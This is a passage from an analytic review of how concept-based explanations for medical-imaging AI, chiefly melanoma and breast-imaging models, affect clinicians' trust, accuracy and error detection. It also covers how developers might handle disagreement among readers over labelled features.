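Suppose 20% of the model's outputs are wrong (q = 0.2), and a clinician accepts 80% of the right outputs (a = 0.8) and 50% of the wrong ones (w = 0.5). Her accuracy is 0.64 + 0.10 = 74%. If an explanation persuades her to accept 95% of the right outputs and 90% of the wrong ones, her accuracy rises to 0.76 + 0.02 = 78%, but she catches only 10% of the errors instead of 50%.

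### Three readings of the same lesions

Chanda and colleagues measured trust, accuracy and agreement with wrong outputs in a single study, using their model that counts melanoma characteristics. The model's balanced accuracy across melanomas and moles was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network, so predicting named features first did not make it less accurate.

The study had three phases, at least two weeks apart, and 116 clinicians completed it. All but one were dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each clinician diagnosed the same 14 lesions in every phase, half of them melanomas, with one lesion shown twice. In the first phase they had no help. In the second they saw the model's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw the features it had detected, with the region for each feature outlined.

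| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with all outputs | Not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with wrong outputs | Not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis clearly helped clinicians, but adding the features raised their accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). With the features, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse, and 30 did the same. Their average accuracy was still below the model's 81%, so a clinician who copied every output would have beaten the average without catching any errors.

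Agreement with wrong outputs rose by 4.8 points (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9). This could also be chance, because the interval includes zero and each clinician saw only about three wrong outputs. But even at the favorable end of the interval, the features reduced agreement with wrong outputs by only about one point, so the study gives fairly good evidence against a large improvement in error detection, at least for this model and way of displaying features.

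The agreement figures may also explain why accuracy hardly changed. Clinicians agreed with the model on 2.4 more lesions per 100 when they saw the features. If 19% of the outputs were wrong, about 1.5 of those extra agreements were with right outputs and 0.9 with wrong ones, so the agreements with wrong outputs offset most of the gain from the right ones.

Some clinicians who agreed with a wrong output would have made the same mistake without the model, since Cino and colleagues found that lesions that mislead neural networks often mislead dermatologists too. Identifying the clinicians who relied too much on the model would require comparing each clinician's aided and unaided diagnoses of the same lesion.

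### How much did trust rise?

Chanda and colleagues report that the features increased clinicians' trust in the model's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Both increases were statistically significant but smaller than these percentages suggest. The published averages imply that, on a scale from 1 to 10, trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or roughly 3.5% each.

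The difference probably comes from averaging the percentage change for each image. If a clinician's trust rises from 4 to 8 on one image and falls from 8 to 4 on another, her average trust stays the same. But the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%.

Trust depended much more on whether the clinician and the model agreed, averaging 7.55 when they gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they didn't. It was almost identical for outputs the model marked as uncertain and those it didn't. Trust could help clinicians catch errors only if it were lower when the model is wrong, and comparing agreement with disagreement doesn't test this.

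The order of the phases could also have affected the results. Clinicians had already diagnosed each lesion twice by the time they saw the features. Nobody told them the lesions were the same, but familiarity may still have made them more confident. A control group that saw the model's diagnosis alone in both later phases would have shown how much of the increase came from the features.

Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from the features (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the largest drop in accuracy when the features were added. This makes sense, because a clinician who can't reliably recognize a feature can't check whether the model was right about it.

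### Did the model and the clinicians give the same reasons?

In the first phase, clinicians also picked features from a list to explain their own diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues compared these choices with the model's by using the Sørensen-Dice coefficient:

D = 2 × (features on both lists) / (features on the first list + features on the second list)

Suppose a dermatologist picks thick reticular lines and grey patterns, while the model outputs thick reticular lines, white lines and black dots near the edge. The two lists share one feature and have five entries in total, so D is 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4. D ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

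The average overlap was 0.27 between the model and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image. The researchers describe this as strong alignment between the model and the clinicians.

The comparison supports part of that claim. The model's reasons resembled a clinician's about as much as another clinician's did, and it would be unfair to expect a model to agree with dermatologists more than they agree with each other. But the overlap was low. The median was close to zero for both comparisons, so in about half of the cases the two lists had nothing in common.

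Some of the mismatch comes from cases where the model and the clinician reached different diagnoses, because the list has separate features for melanomas and moles. For cases where their diagnoses matched, the published figures give an average overlap of about 0.33. The overlap was 0.46 when both diagnoses were melanoma and 0.23 when both were mole.

Unlike kappa, the coefficient doesn't correct for chance. The list has ten melanoma features, three of which apply only to special cases such as lesions on the face. If two people each picked two of the other seven at random, their average overlap would be 0.29. The 0.46 for melanomas is higher, but people choose some features more often than others, which would raise the overlap expected by chance.

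Low overlap limits what a clinician can learn from a mismatch. As an illustration, suppose 19% of the model's outputs are wrong, and that its features have nothing in common with the dermatologist's in 50% of cases when it is right and 70% when it is wrong. The probability that an output is wrong, given that the lists share nothing, is

(0.19 × 0.70) / (0.19 × 0.70 + 0.81 × 0.50) = 0.25

The mismatch raises the clinician's estimate that the output is wrong only from 19% to 25%. If she rejected every output with a mismatch, three quarters of her rejections would be of correct outputs.

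Low overlap between a dermatologist's features and the model's doesn't necessarily mean that she would reject the model's features. The clinicians chose features to justify a diagnosis and didn't have to mark everything they saw. If the model reports white lines that a dermatologist left off her list, she may look again and agree that they are there. The overlap measures whether clinicians and the model give the same reasons. Checking whether the features are present would require asking clinicians about each one the model reports.

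### Reasons that came from the diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues told the dermatologists who annotated the training images whether each lesion was a melanoma, and asked them to select the features that explained the diagnosis. They did this so that no image would be lost because an annotator misdiagnosed it. However, some annotators may have marked a doubtful feature because it fitted the diagnosis they were given, and a model trained on such labels could report features that make its wrong diagnoses look well supported.

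The list entry "melanoma simulator" caused a more obvious problem. It describes a mole that looks like a melanoma, so it is closer to a conclusion than a visible feature. One annotator chose it for most of the moles. The researchers counted a feature as present if any annotator had selected it for that image, and "melanoma simulator" became the model's most common explanation for moles. Many clinicians in the study disagreed with that explanation.

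This may explain why trust was somewhat higher when the model and the clinician gave similar reasons for a melanoma diagnosis (a correlation of 0.23), but not when both said mole (−0.10). Even the positive correlation isn't evidence that clinicians catch errors, because a clinician and a model can share reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

### Why did a later study find a gain?

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) again compared the two kinds of help, with 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, first with the model's diagnosis alone and at least two weeks later with its features as well. There was no unaided phase. The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, using a webcam for 51 and a dedicated device for the other 25.

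Dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the features as well (p = 0.013). Over 16 lesions each, that 2.8-point gain is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20, and stayed the same for 22. The gain was similar in size in the webcam group and the smaller group with the dedicated device, but it was significant only in the webcam group.

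The researchers suggest three reasons why their results differed from those of the earlier study. The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, while the earlier participants also rated their confidence and trust. The model was more accurate than the earlier one, at 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data. The model also showed only its most confident explanation, while the earlier one showed every feature it had detected, including doubtful ones.

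All three explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them separately. The two results may also differ less than their p-values suggest. Calculated from those p-values, the 95% interval for the gain is about −1.0 to 2.8 points in the first study and 0.6 to 5.0 in the second. The intervals overlap, and a difference of 1.9 points between two studies of this size could easily be due to chance. Together, the studies are consistent with a benefit of one or two points.

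To improve the model's accuracy on new images, the researchers gave it a separate output for the diagnosis and trained that output on images with and without feature labels. The diagnosis no longer follows from counting the detected features, so an outsider can't repeat the last step as she could with the earlier model. This makes it harder to check whether the detected features are enough to explain the diagnosis.

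The study also doesn't show whether the gain came from catching errors. The dermatologists could have become more accurate just by accepting more of the model's correct outputs. Among the 753 readings in the main eye-tracking analysis, disagreements with the model fell from 109 to 95 when the features were added.

Eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations, or pauses of the eye on one spot, when they disagreed with the model. With features, they averaged 22.7 fixations when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Without features, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. But when the model was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference in fixations with and without features. If the features had helped dermatologists notice errors, the dermatologists might have examined those lesions for longer, though the number of fixations can't show what they were thinking.

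### When people can edit the features

In both melanoma studies, clinicians could read the features but not change them. Concept bottleneck models also let users change the features (intervention). *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether intervention helps people, in 705 members of the public recruited online, not clinicians.

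In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs as one of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items under one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer, the answer with six features marked present or absent, or the same display with features they could edit. The bird features included a striped chest and a white throat, and the email features included time pressure. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

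The table shows how often people gave the right answer. The figures marked "about" aren't in the paper. They are calculated from the overall figures and the figures for cases where the model's output was right, and rounding could shift them by four or five points.

| Help | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
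| Answer and features | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable features | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

In both experiments, people who saw features did better than people with no help, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the answer.

The bird results show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of error detection. All three kinds of help made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, people without help seem to have done best, and those who could see the features but not edit them may have done no better than guessing. The differences for wrong outputs weren't statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain, but nothing suggests that features helped people avoid the model's mistakes.

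The features did help with emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw the features answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). This is the most direct evidence in these studies that named features can improve error detection. But there were only six misclassified emails, and only four misclassified photographs in the bird experiment, so a few unusual items could have influenced either result.

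Surprisingly, the benefit appeared for emails, whose features were more subjective. When two of the researchers labelled the features, they initially agreed on 74% of the labels for emails and 90% for birds. Familiarity may matter more than clear definitions. Most people have seen fraudulent emails and can judge whether "time pressure" is a good reason to distrust one, but few know how a Savannah sparrow differs from a Le Conte's sparrow. If familiarity does matter more, experienced dermatologists may be better able to use features than the bird results suggest.

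### Did people correct the right features?

Participants mostly edited features that the model had got wrong. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong features and 5% of the right ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. But they left two thirds of the wrong bird features unchanged, although Bogani and colleagues had picked photographs in which every feature was clearly visible.

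About a third of the people who could edit features never did. The rest were 86% accurate on birds, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer. This comparison is less reliable than the original one, because people who chose to edit may have been more attentive from the start. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that excluding people who never edited made no significant difference for emails. Even those who edited were 65% accurate on birds that the model had misclassified, no better than the estimate for people without help.

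Feature errors may also make people reject a correct output. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, people who couldn't edit the features tended to follow a correct output less often when more of its features were wrong. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The first group's trend wasn't significant by itself, but the difference between the two groups' trends was (p = 0.042).

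A dermatologist could often disagree with a model about some features, even if the model were perfect. If she distrusts the diagnosis each time, she will reject some correct diagnoses. Editing a disputed feature would let her test whether it changes the result.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottleneck models are most likely to help when the task is hard, the features are easy to identify, and people actively use the editing function. Melanoma is hard to diagnose, but many of its features are also hard to identify. They also describe an earlier study by Furby and colleagues that tested a bottleneck model on participants with expertise in dermatology. No group in that study worked without help or saw only the diagnosis, so we can't tell from it what the features added.

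### What have other studies with clinicians measured?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median study had ten clinicians. Heatmaps and related methods were used in 37 studies, and named features in only six.

In the largest of the six studies, on ultrasound in pregnancy, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in about 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred named features to heatmaps because they found them more clinically relevant. These results show what clinicians liked, but a clinician can find a landmark useful without being more likely to notice that the model is wrong about the scan.

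In a study of prostate MRI, seven readers used interactive explanations based on named features. The review reports that their understanding, trust and accuracy in assigning PI-RADS scores improved. PI-RADS is the standard scale for grading how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. Two earlier studies, each with ten radiologists, tested heatmaps and similar methods on prostate MRI. In one, the radiologists rated the explanations poorly, partly because the explanations pointed to the wrong places. In the other, the explanations didn't improve lesion detection.

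Ud Din and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters. They may be right, but the studies also differed in design, and seven readers are too few to settle the question. Under the review's criteria, any study with fewer than ten clinicians has a high risk of bias. The positive result also doesn't show how the readers responded when the model was wrong.

The review's tables link five of the six studies to a specific named-feature method. The other two of these five add little detail. One measured trust and effects on decisions, and the other assessed understanding only indirectly. None of the five is among the studies that examined whether clinicians accept wrong outputs. The table below compares the studies in this section.

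| Study | Liking | Trust | Accuracy | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, three phases | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues, eye tracking | No | No | Yes | No, only fixations on wrong outputs |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails and birds | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not with clinicians |
| Pregnancy ultrasound | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gastroenterology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
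| Prostate MRI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ud Din and colleagues nevertheless write that methods based on examples and named features support well-calibrated diagnosis without making clinicians complacent. For named features, they cite the ultrasound and gastroenterology studies. Neither is in the review's list of studies on clinicians accepting wrong outputs, so the claim goes beyond the evidence.

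In the study that comes closest to testing this, six clinicians saw scores for named attributes alongside typical example images. These explanations made the clinicians more confident in the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. The review also mentions a larger experiment, which it excluded because people had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not make them less likely to rely on wrong suggestions.

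Across all types of explanation, results were much better for perceived usefulness and trust than for error detection. Of the studies that measured each outcome directly, 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered the explanations useful, and 24 of 33 found that trust increased. Only six studies directly tested safety, mainly by examining what clinicians did when the model was wrong. Two reported a benefit, two harm, one no effect, and one mixed results.

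Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians think again. One showed similar past cases. The other, with ten clinicians, presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, which improved accuracy and brought clinicians' trust closer to the model's actual reliability. A melanoma model could similarly list the absent blue-white veil as evidence against melanoma and the atypical network as evidence for it.

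## Can disagreement be reduced or shown in the explanation?

A list of evidence for and against melanoma helps only if its entries are right, and dermatologists often disagree about them. Developers can try to resolve these disagreements before training, for example by defining the features more clearly or using fewer of them. They can also keep the disagreements in the data and show them to the user.

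### Talking it over

Actinic keratoses are rough, scaly patches on sun-damaged skin that can turn into skin cancer. Dermatologists count and grade them by eye. *Actinic keratosis metrics* (Burstein and Maibach, 2024) reviews eight studies of how well observers agree in these assessments. Two of the studies measured agreement before and after the dermatologists discussed their method.

In a 2013 study by Chen and colleagues, 12 dermatologists assessed nine patients. The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients:

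ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance from readers and error)

If the variance between patients is 30 and the readers add a variance of 20, the ICC is 30/50, or 0.6. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when the readers' scores vary so much that they hardly distinguish one patient from another.

Before the discussion, the ICC ranged from −0.06 for counting small patches to 0.54 for counting thickened ones. Afterwards, it ranged from 0.12 for the area of affected skin to 0.66 for the total count. These four figures are for different measures, so they don't show how much agreement on any one measure improved. Agreement was better overall, but it was still very poor for the area of affected skin.

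In a 2001 study by Weinstock and colleagues, seven dermatologists counted patches on nine patients before and after a discussion. The spread between their total counts fell from 0.45 to 0.24. If those figures are on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for the kind of statistical model the study used, a dermatologist one standard deviation above the average counted about 57% more patches than average before the discussion and 27% more afterwards. This is a real improvement, though practice at counting may have contributed to it.

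Familiarity with a scale seems to help too. In another study in the review, eight examiners graded 96 photographs on a new scale, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.71. The investigators who developed the scale agreed better than those with no training in it.

Discussion should help most when readers see the same thing but apply different thresholds, as the three pathology assessors seem to have done with dividing cells. It should help less when a sign is faint. It can also teach everyone the same mistake, which raises kappa without making the labels more accurate. The patient's dermatologist took no part in the discussion, so unless the vendor publishes the definitions the annotators settled on, she will compare "atypical pigment network present" with her own idea of atypical.

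Definitions also need to account for patients' skin color. Li and colleagues recommend that labelling guidelines describe color signs as they look on dark skin, where erythema often appears violet or dusky instead of red. Such descriptions could help a reader who sees the change but doesn't recognize it as erythema, though not if the photograph doesn't show the change.

### Keeping fewer features

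Developers could drop the features that readers dispute most if the rest still support a diagnosis. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, tested how many features a diagnosis needs. They combined four collections into 20,411 records, each labeled for SkinCon's 48 features and assigned one of nine broad disease categories. They predicted the category from the feature labels alone.

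The AUC was 0.829 with all 48 features, 0.711 with only the 16 shape features, and 0.690 with only the ten colors, so a useful list needs a mixture of feature types. The researchers then removed features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced performance least. They could remove 18 before the AUC fell significantly, but only eight when they used average precision, which is more sensitive to wrong cases near the top of a ranking.

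These results suggest that a list of 30 or 40 features could do about as well as 48 on this task. They don't show which features are useless, because a feature may look redundant only because a related one is still on the list. The labels are also rough. For two of the collections, a language model extracted the features from captions, so a feature that a caption doesn't mention counts as absent.

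Wermelinger and colleagues didn't measure reader agreement, and readers may disagree about a useful feature. Removing brown color, or hyperpigmentation, hurt performance more than removing any other single feature, so a developer who chose features only by usefulness would rank it first. But in SkinCon, one of the four collections, that label varies strongly with skin tone. Architectural disorder is a better candidate for skin lesions because it combined fairly good agreement with a strong link to melanoma.

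A shorter list would make the presence check easier. Under the earlier assumptions, with a kappa of 0.42 for each feature, a perfect model matches all of one reader's labels in 31% of photographs when the list has six features and in 56% when it has three.

However, the dropped features may have carried information about the diagnosis. *DermKG* (2026) studied diagnosis of 113 diseases from 48 skin features, without images. It found that the features firmly limit how well any method can name the disease, but limit naming its broad category much less. A list long enough to separate inflammation from cancer may therefore be too short to tell one disease from another. The model may then recover the missing information through leakage, and the explanation becomes easier to confirm but less complete.

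### Measuring instead of judging

An explanation could give some features as measurements. It could report a lesion's diameter in millimeters instead of "large lesion", and the variation in line thickness instead of "irregular network". Regression concept vectors already use measurements of this kind to test trained models.

A number that people estimate by eye isn't necessarily more reproducible than a qualitative judgement. After their discussion, Chen's dermatologists agreed less on affected skin area than on any other measure. Software that measured the area would at least give the same result each time it ran on the same photograph. An auditor could repeat the measurement with a different program, which is a stronger check that a feature is present than asking a second dermatologist for an impression.

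But the software has to locate the lesion's edge, and many lesions fade gradually into the surrounding skin. Suppose a round mole is 6 mm across and the software draws its outline 0.5 mm too far out on every side. The measured diameter is then 7 mm, and the measured area rises from 28.3 to 38.5 square millimeters, an error of 36%, because area depends on the square of the diameter. If the model classifies anything above 6 mm as large, the same mistake would cause it to classify a 5.5 mm mole as large.

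The program also needs a scale. It can get one from the camera's magnification or from a ruler in the photograph, but a melanoma model might misuse the ruler. One solution is to read the scale and then remove the ruler before the image reaches the classifier.

People still have to choose the cut-off for "atypical", but once it is a number, everyone can see it and apply it the same way.

### Training on the votes

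If three of five dermatologists mark an atypical network in the patient's photograph, a majority vote records the feature as 1, while a soft label records 0.6, the share who marked it.

The choice changes what the model learns. The usual training loss for a feature with label t and score p is

loss = −[t × ln(p) + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

| Network score | Loss with the majority label, 1 | Loss with the soft label, 0.6 |
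|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

Training on the majority label pushes the network's score toward 1, whereas the loss with the soft label is lowest at exactly 0.6. In the earlier formula for the patient's lesion, lowering the score from 1 to 0.6 reduces the melanoma probability from 0.43 to 0.29, so the readers' disagreement affects the diagnosis.

The soft label also depends less on who is on the panel. If 60% of all dermatologists would mark the network, a random panel of five has a 32% chance of voting "absent" by majority. The share from five readers is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.22, but it doesn't record a close vote as certain.

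An explanation could then read "about three in five dermatologists would mark this network as atypical". If the patient's dermatologist disagreed, that alone would be weak evidence of a fault. An auditor could test the claim by collecting many photographs with a score near 0.6 and checking whether independent readers mark the feature about 60% of the time.

Soft labels, like a majority vote, can't correct an error that the whole panel makes. They also make a score of 0.6 harder to interpret, because it can have several causes, such as disagreement within the panel or leakage. Rounding the scores is a simple test for leakage, but it would also remove the legitimate information about disagreement.

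### When the person correcting the model is unsure

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when users express doubt during an intervention. A user who is 70% sure of a feature sets its score to 0.7 instead of 1. The paper tests this with simulated doubt on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and with real doubt on bird photographs.

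When models had been trained only on labels that expressed no uncertainty, even low levels of simulated user uncertainty made corrections much less useful. Training on uncertain labels helped, even when their level of uncertainty differed from the user's, but too much uncertainty in the labels made the models worse.

Results on the bird dataset depend heavily on how doubt is recorded. The online workers who labelled it could mark a label only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues tried different numerical values for "probably", and the choice sometimes dramatically changed accuracy after corrections. They then asked 89 people to each give percentages for every feature of two birds. The models still had difficulty using corrections based on these more detailed answers, and some corrections turned a right prediction into a wrong one.

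Many people also misjudged their own certainty. On average, their low percentages were too low and their high ones too high, and the most common answers were 0 and 100. A dermatologist's answer of "90%" may need a correction specific to her before the model can use it.

Corrections worked much better when the researchers pooled the workers' answers across all photographs of a species, but this result is probably less impressive than it looks. Pooling reduces noise, and it also helps to reveal the species, as the species-level labels did in the earlier bird experiments.

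No clinicians took part in the study. Personal doubt also differs from disagreement, because two dermatologists can each be certain and still give opposite labels. The study supports letting users enter a probability, but a hospital would still need to collect separate labels from its dermatologists to find out how often they disagree.

### Model uncertainty and reader disagreement

A score of 0.6 may mean that the model was trained on few lesions like this one, or that it was trained on many but readers disagreed about them. More training images would reduce the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic or model uncertainty, but wouldn't settle disagreement among dermatologists about what "atypical" means.

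Probabilistic feature models try to show doubt by predicting a distribution for each feature instead of a single number. In the evidential version that Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024) propose in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models* for skin disease, the network outputs two numbers for each feature: α for the evidence that it is present and β for the evidence that it is absent. Both are at least 1. They define a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1, with

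score = α / (α + β)

uncertainty = 2 / (α + β)

| α | β | Score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An ordinary bottleneck model would show the same score for the lesions in the top two rows. The evidential model shows that the evidence is sparse for one and plentiful but conflicting for the other. Gao and colleagues report better feature predictions with this method and suggest correcting the most uncertain features first.

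Gao and colleagues' loss uses one yes-or-no label per feature and image, so training never includes two readers' conflicting labels for the same photograph. The training therefore doesn't guarantee that the middle row means "readers disagree". *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (2020), which also uses a Beta distribution, acknowledges that its model measures both kinds of uncertainty together. In Li and colleagues' erythema audit, the evidential uncertainty was no better than chance at finding possible missing labels.

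*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) estimates model uncertainty separately from disagreement among annotators. Its model has five small predictors that score the same features. If they score a feature at 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, the model reports the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 and uses the variance of the five scores as its measure of model uncertainty. A separate output is trained to predict how much the annotators disagreed. A developer could respond to high model uncertainty by collecting more data, and to high predicted disagreement by sending the case to a person.

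The tests used text, such as restaurant reviews. The table compares the smallest version of the model with the best of four other bottleneck models. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted ambiguity and the annotators' ambiguity, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Text | Best other bottleneck model | Separate output for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.356 | 0.742 |
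| Online posts rated for toxicity | 0.271 | 0.412 |
| Comments labelled with emotions | 0.118 | 0.183 |

The gain is large for restaurant reviews and small for emotions. The large gain needs some caution because Mukherjee and colleagues measured ambiguity in the reviews by how often annotators answered "unknown", and people can agree completely that a review doesn't mention the noise level. Model uncertainty was only weakly correlated with errors on the reviews (0.251), and accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 70.4% for a standard bottleneck model.

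*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) follows a similar plan. It trains one output on the entropy of the annotators' labels, which is 0 bits for a unanimous panel and 0.97 for a three-to-two vote. The correlation between the model's two kinds of uncertainty fell to about zero, but stayed above 0.7 in other models. A training penalty pushes the two apart, so the low correlation doesn't by itself show that each measures what it should.

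Some evidence from medicine suggests that a model can learn how divided a panel is. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) used diagnoses from seven pathologists. The model produced a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.08 for a case on which all seven agreed, and one with a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.17 for a case on which only four agreed. These cases were selected examples, and disagreement about features may be harder to learn than disagreement about diagnoses.

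Separate uncertainties for each feature also don't show how the features depend on each other. If 60% of readers would mark an atypical network and 60% would mark irregular streaks, between 20% and 60% would mark both, depending on how much the two groups overlap. *Evidential Copula Concept Embedding Models* proposes a way to model this dependence.

### Treating a label as a preference

Developers who have only one label per image can't calculate the share of readers who chose it, but they can make training less sensitive to wrong labels. To do this, Penaloza and colleagues adapted preference optimization, a technique for training language models on people's choices between two answers. Their method assumes that the recorded label is better than an alternative, but not that it is always right.

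During training, the model makes a random guess based on its own score. A network score of 0.9 produces the guess "present" nine times out of ten. If the guess matches the recorded label, nothing changes. If it doesn't, training moves the score towards the label. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The average size of the update is

ordinary training: 1 − q

preference optimization: (1 − q)²

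With q = 0.6, the update falls from 0.4 to 0.16. When the label contradicts a confident model, with q = 0.1, the update falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. Penaloza and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, wrong labels distort these updates no more than they distort ordinary ones.

The table shows their results for birds, including the test in which labels were more likely to be wrong when the worker was less confident.

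| Feature labels | Training | Birds identified | Feature AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 75.3% | 0.937 |
| Original | Preference | 80.0% | 0.952 |
| Errors linked to confidence | Ordinary | 73.3% | 0.876 |
| Errors linked to confidence | Preference | 79.3% | 0.913 |

The method helped with both sets of labels and is easy to add. On photographs of celebrities, though, the average feature AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.857 with the original labels.

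Preference training may also make a model's scores better reflect uncertainty. In one example, researchers covered a bird so that its white underparts were no longer visible. The ordinary model gave "white underparts" a score of 0.01, which would suggest they weren't white, while the preference-trained model gave 0.53. For a lesion under a strip of tape, a score of 0.53 would better reflect the uncertainty about what the tape hides.

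However, the score doesn't estimate the share of readers who would mark the feature. If 60% of the labels on a large set of nearly identical photographs are "present", ordinary training settles at a score of 0.60, where the upward and downward updates balance. By the formula above, preference optimization settles at about 0.55.

It also can't repair a mistake the model has learned from its labels, because the guess then usually matches the label and nothing changes.

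### A breast-imaging model that writes its reasons

In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (March 2026) describe MedCBR, a model that adds clinical guidelines to the labels instead of changing the loss. They point out that breast-imaging labels are often noisy or incomplete, partly because readers disagree.

The method has three stages. A vision-language model first writes a report for each training image, using the recorded features, the diagnosis, and guidelines based on BI-RADS (the standard vocabulary and risk scale for breast imaging). An image model then learns from the images and reports together to predict the features and the diagnosis. Finally, a language model uses those predictions and the guidelines to write an explanation.

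MedCBR reached an AUC of 0.942 for ultrasound and 0.840 for mammography. The same kind of image network without features or reports reached 0.935 and 0.824, and a bottleneck model built on that network reached 0.918 and 0.818. MedCBR also recognized the features better than the models it was compared with.

This accuracy doesn't show that the reports resolved any disagreement. One radiologist labelled all 15 features in the main ultrasound collection, so nobody can tell which labels a second radiologist would have disputed. A report based on a wrong label may just reword it. The report writer was also given the diagnosis, which could influence how it described a doubtful feature.

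MedCBR computes both the features and the diagnosis directly from the image network's internal numbers, so the diagnosis wouldn't change if a radiologist corrected "spiculated margin" to "absent". The instructions to the final language model include the words "Assuming the diagnosis is correct", so a wrong diagnosis also gets a justification. In one error, the system classified a benign lesion as malignant and explained that the regular shape didn't rule out cancer. On bird photographs, however, the language model sometimes pointed out features that contradicted a field guide.

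A radiologist who did not know the biopsy results scored explanations for 20 randomly selected cases on whether they interpreted each feature correctly, combined the features sensibly, and assigned the right risk category under the guidelines. The table compares these scores with diagnostic performance on ultrasound. Sensitivity is the share of cancers a system detects, and specificity is the share of benign lesions it recognizes as benign.

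| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Interpretation | Combination | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 30.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| MedGemma-4B | 35.0% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| MedCBR | 82.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86% |

Qwen2.5VL, a general vision-language model, missed most of the cancers and recognized none of the benign lesions, yet its explanations got almost perfect marks. An explanation can apply the guidelines correctly to features that aren't in the image. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that such models may choose features that make the explanation simple. MedCBR's high marks are therefore evidence that its explanations are plausible, but separate checks would be needed to show that the features are in the image and that the model used them.

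### What an auditor would need

None of these methods lets an outsider measure disagreement that the developer never recorded. The evidence suggests vendors should publish the items in the table below. This list is an inference from the studies, and no standard requires it.

| Published data | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Each reader's label for every test image | Calculate the share of readers who marked a feature, and find readers with unusual thresholds |
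| Agreement for each feature and patient group, with the number of images each reader marked | Separate real disagreement from the effect of a rare feature |
| The definitions the readers used | Repeat the labelling with other readers |
| The model's feature scores and diagnosis for the same images | Compare the model with each reader, and test whether a score of 0.6 matches a 60% share |

The readers should work independently, without knowing the diagnosis or seeing the model's output. If they first see "atypical pigment network present" in that output, they may keep looking for a network until they find one.

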